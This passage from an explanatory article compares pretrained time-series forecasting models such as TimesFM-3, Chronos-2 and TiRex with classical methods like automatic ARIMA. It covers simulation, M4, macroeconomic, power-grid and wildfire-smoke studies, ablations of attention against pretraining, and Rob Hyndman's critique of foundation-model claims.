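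Automatic ARIMA did worst on seasonal series with only 24 monthly values, or two yearly cycles. It was given the period of 12 but selected a non-seasonal model every time, because two cycles are too few to estimate a seasonal one. The seasonal naive forecast, which has no parameters to estimate, did best on these series. In a variant with randomly drawn parameters, the classical methods had to detect the period themselves, and the seasonal naive forecast was no longer a strong competitor. The worst ratios were then almost equal, at 1.55 for TimesFM-3 and 1.58 for automatic ARIMA, although ARIMA's forecasts had not improved.

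With at least four yearly cycles, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on the seasonal ARIMA process. Written out with the study's parameters, that process is

xₜ = 0.6xₜ₋₁ + 1.5xₜ₋₁₂ − 0.9xₜ₋₁₃ − 0.5xₜ₋₂₄ + 0.3xₜ₋₂₅ + εₜ

The best one-step forecast is thus a fixed weighted sum of five past values. Once ARIMA has the right form, it needs to estimate only two coefficients, while TimesFM-3 has to infer the whole rule from the window. Even the seasonal naive forecast beat TimesFM-3 on this process at every length. Adding sine and cosine covariates for the month raised TimesFM-3's error in seven of eight seasonal combinations.

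When demand is mostly zero, the choice of error measure can create an apparent gain. TimesFM-3 had a MASE more than 20% below that of the best general-purpose classical method, but always forecasting zero gave an even lower MASE. Forecasts of the median score best on MASE, and the median here is zero or close to it. A shop that used either forecast to order stock would keep running out.

The other pretrained models were less robust than TimesFM-3. The worst ratio was 2.18 for TimesFM-2.5, 2.75 for Chronos-2 and 3.06 for Chronos-Bolt, so pretraining a transformer is not enough to prevent large failures.

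### From 12 steps to 48

Ebrahim and colleagues then generated the nine processes again with a 48-step horizon. The table gives the worst ratios, excluding the saturating-growth process.

| Steps ahead | TimesFM-3 | Automatic ARIMA |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 | 1.31 | 2.11 |
| 13–24 | 1.39 | 1.60 |
| 25–48 | 1.80 | 1.41 |

Beyond 24 steps, automatic ARIMA has the smaller worst case, but TimesFM-3 is still slightly closer to the best method in the median combination, at 1.06 compared with 1.09.

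Saturating growth produced the largest failure. With 200 past values, the series has already levelled off near 200 by the time the forecast begins, and it stays there. TimesFM-3's average forecast falls to 128 by step 48, Chronos-2's to 146 and TimesFM-2.5's to 98. Over the whole horizon, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 8.37, compared with 2.51 for automatic ARIMA and 1.11 for seasonal naive, which for this process repeats the last value.

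The study could not establish the cause. The forecasts move towards the mean of the lookback window, about 67 by the growth formula, so the models may be biased towards that mean. Another possibility is that they treated a single rise as half of a long cycle. Forecasting the same plateau after histories with different means would help to separate these explanations.

### M4 and macroeconomic data

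Ebrahim and colleagues also forecast the official 18-month test period of 1,000 monthly series from the M4 competition. The competition's score averages two error measures, each divided by the same measure for a seasonally adjusted naive forecast, so a score of 1 matches that forecast and lower scores are better.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| FFORMA, second in M4 | 0.831 |
| ES-RNN, winner of M4 | 0.848 |
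| TiRex, pretrained | 0.855 |
| Chronos-2 | 0.860 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.862 |
| Average of Theta, ETS and ARIMA | 0.868 |
| Automatic ARIMA | 0.891 |

Four entries in the 2018 M4 competition beat every pretrained model, and TimesFM-3 is level with the entries that came fifth to seventh. It does so without tuning, but its developers may have had access to the M4 data.

Most of the pretrained model's advantage over ARIMA disappears once ARIMA has enough data. When the methods received only the last 24 months, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.046 and automatic ARIMA 1.175, a difference of 11%. With the full histories (median length 281 months), the errors were 0.929 and 0.939, a difference of about 1%.

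Another test covered 101 US macroeconomic series from January 2025 to June 2026, a period after TimesFM-3's documented training data ends. TimesFM-3's mean MASE was 0.607, compared with 0.540 for automatic ARIMA, a difference that was not statistically significant. A few series raised TimesFM-3's average because the model extended recent movements, such as the 2024 interest-rate cuts, too far. This is the opposite of its error on the plateau, so a general tendency to return to the mean cannot explain all its failures.

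### Lead times in power grids and wildfire smoke

Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, tested older pretrained models on five-minute data from the Texas grid. Without further training, TimesFM's day-ahead mean absolute errors were 9.3% of peak for solar power, 8.7% for wind and 7.8% for electricity demand, which Za'ter and Hodge consider too high for grid operation. Further training on a year of local data reduced the errors to 3.7%, 3.8% and 2.8%.

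With this extra training, TimesFM's solar error rose from 2.1% at one hour to 2.6% at six hours and 3.7% at 24. Za'ter and Hodge report that the best pretrained models had nearly half the error of an LSTM and a convolutional network one hour ahead for solar and wind, and that the gap narrowed noticeably by 24 hours. But the narrowing was modest, since TimesFM's error at 24 hours was still 41% below the convolutional network's for both solar and wind, and 22% below it for demand.

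For wildfire smoke, however, a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads the input window in both directions) beat every pretrained model tested at 6, 12 and 24 hours ahead. Huang, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events*, forecast hourly concentrations of fine particles at 79 Californian stations from the previous 48 hours. The errors below are averages over the three lead times.

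| Model | Mean absolute error (µg/m³) |
|---|---|
| BiLSTM, trained on smoke data | 5.16 |
| LSTM, trained on smoke data | 5.28 |
| Chronos-2, with further training | 5.43 |
| Four pretrained models, zero-shot | 5.56–5.92 |
| Transformer, trained on smoke data | 5.76 |
| Last value repeated | 6.44 |

The BiLSTM was also better at warning of hazardous smoke. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed warnings and false alarms, was 0.63, while no pretrained model exceeded 0.54.

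Two features of the test favour the BiLSTM. A history of 48 hours fills only one and a half of TimesFM's patches, so its attention layers have almost nothing to compare. The 1.73 million records also contain only about 650,000 distinct measurements, because one station can serve several fires at once. Huang and colleagues split the training and test data by fire rather than by hour, so some test measurements probably also appeared in training. This overlap could have helped only the models trained on the smoke data.

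### Whether attention or pretraining earns the gains

PatchTST-FM is useful for this question because Wen and colleagues used an ordinary patch transformer and varied one part of its training at a time. The full model has 20 layers and patches of 16 values. Its training data combine 132 real datasets with artificial periodic series and random mixtures of real series. On GIFT-Eval and TIME, its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5.

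The table shows how several choices affect GIFT-Eval results, again relative to seasonal naive. The last row compares models of about 30 million parameters trained the same way.

| Change | MASE before | MASE after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding artificial and mixed series to the real data | 0.790 | 0.712 | 10% |
| Hiding blocks of eight patches instead of single patches | 0.750 | 0.696 | 7% |
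| Reading 8,192 past values instead of 2,048 | 0.721 | 0.696 | 3% |
| Using attention instead of an MLP-Mixer | 0.745 | 0.731 | 2% |

An MLP-Mixer combines patches with a small feed-forward network whose weights depend on each patch's position, not on its content. Replacing it with attention helps less than the changes to the training data and the masking. Similarly, Liang and colleagues found that fixed mixing weights often worked nearly as well as attention in models trained on one dataset. Here the Mixer also had to forecast unseen series with many different periods, so even zero-shot forecasting does not depend on attention.

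Two other replacements did worse. Mamba-2, a network that carries information forward in a state, had a MASE of 0.755, and a convolutional network had 0.791. In its default configuration, the convolutional network can use at most 82 patches in either direction, or about 1,300 time steps. Its larger error may come from this limit rather than the lack of content-dependent weights.

The middle two rows come from models whose training data overlap with 23 of the 97 test cases. Broader training data also seem to help on new series. On TIME, which contains none of the training series, the version trained on the larger collection had a 1.4% lower error than the version trained without the overlap. All the comparisons use single training runs, and Wen and colleagues did not replace attention in larger models, where it might matter more.

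The power-grid study separates the effects of pretraining and attention in another way. The table shows day-ahead solar forecasting errors, as a percentage of peak output, after training on part or all of the local data.

| Model | Self-attention | Pretrained | 20% of local data | All local data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-Bolt | Yes | Yes | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| TimesFM | Yes | Yes | 8.4 | 3.7 |
| Tiny Time Mixer | No | Yes | 7.8 | 4.7 |
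| TimeXer | Yes | No | 14.2 | 3.9 |
| PatchTST | Yes | No | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| LSTM | No | No | 27.1 | 6.7 |

With little local data, pretraining reduces the error by about 40% or more, and the pretrained model without attention does as well as those with it. With all the data, TimesFM leads TimeXer by only 4%. The two transformers trained from scratch also clearly beat the LSTM, but they differ from it in much more than attention. On wildfire smoke, the LSTM beat the transformer.

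Further training can also change how a model responds to a pattern without changing the model's architecture. Zhang and colleagues trained Chronos-2 on pairs of original and altered windows. On new series, this improved its response score by 20% and its MASE by 4%. When they trained it only to follow the alterations, its response score improved by 21% but its MASE worsened by 12%.

### Rivals without self-attention

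Tiny Time Mixer, a Mixer with only about a million parameters, had a zero-shot solar error of 14.0% in the grid study, the highest of the five pretrained models. Za'ter and Hodge list its maximum window as 256 readings, which cover just 21 hours at five-minute intervals. This is less than a full daily cycle, so the result is weak evidence of what Mixers can do with a longer window.

TiRex is stronger evidence. It has 35 million parameters and uses xLSTM, a modern form of the LSTM. On TIME, its relative MASE was 0.681, 3% above the much larger Chronos-2's. On the M4 sample, it scored slightly better than Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, and it had the lowest error of any method when histories were only 24 months long. In the simulation study, its worst ratio was 2.24, lower than Chronos-2's but far above TimesFM-3's.

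Like the transformers, TiRex takes patches as input, so information from an old observation passes through fewer state updates than in the early recurrent forecasters. This weakens the path-length argument for attention. FlowState, a state-space model, instead updates its state at every time step and uses a scaling factor to adapt to different sampling rates. Wen and colleagues describe its performance as strong for a 9.1-million-parameter model pretrained on a single public collection of real data. They add that nobody has yet shown that such models keep improving with size, as transformers do.

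These models differ in training data as well as architecture, so their rankings cannot show exactly how much attention contributes. They do show that a forecaster without attention can come close to the leading transformers.

### The developers' case and Hyndman's reply

Jain and Sen argue that one model can now forecast many kinds of series without separate training, and can use related series and known future events. Rob Hyndman, a statistician who helped design the standard automatic ARIMA procedure, partly agrees. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, published six days before the release of TimesFM-3, Hyndman (2026) called such models "a real shift in how forecasts get produced", but did not think anyone had yet shown a general gain in accuracy.

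Published comparisons often use poorly implemented classical methods or leave out strong ones. Leakage can also be indirect. A model that has seen how the COVID pandemic affected one series may have an advantage on other series from the same months, even if it never saw those series. Hyndman therefore recommends that organisations test models on their own data, forecasting from a succession of past dates.

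Ebrahim and colleagues address the complaint about weak baselines better than most studies do. Their baselines include combinations of classical methods and the best M4 entries, and they repeated the seasonal tests with a second software package. That check exposed one faulty ETS result but confirmed the main failures. They did not find TimesFM-3 to be generally more accurate, which supports Hyndman's view.

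Classical methods vary widely in speed, although Hyndman also describes them as fast and needing little computation. In the study's timings, a forecast took 9 milliseconds with Theta, 107 with ETS and 2,370 with automatic ARIMA, each on one processor core. TimesFM-3 took 47 milliseconds on a processor with 12 threads and 25 on a consumer graphics card, but it needs about 1.3 gigabytes of memory and its licence does not allow commercial use.

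The evidence for using related series is mixed. Jain and Sen report that TimesFM-3 ranks higher on the benchmarks when it can use other variables. Zhang and colleagues removed such inputs from several models and found that most errors fell or hardly changed. But when several series shared a common movement, removing the others raised TimesFM-3's MASE by 0.12. One of the largest benefits, 0.41, came from giving covariates to TimesFM-2.5. That model's network reads only one series at a time, so attention between variables cannot have produced the gain.
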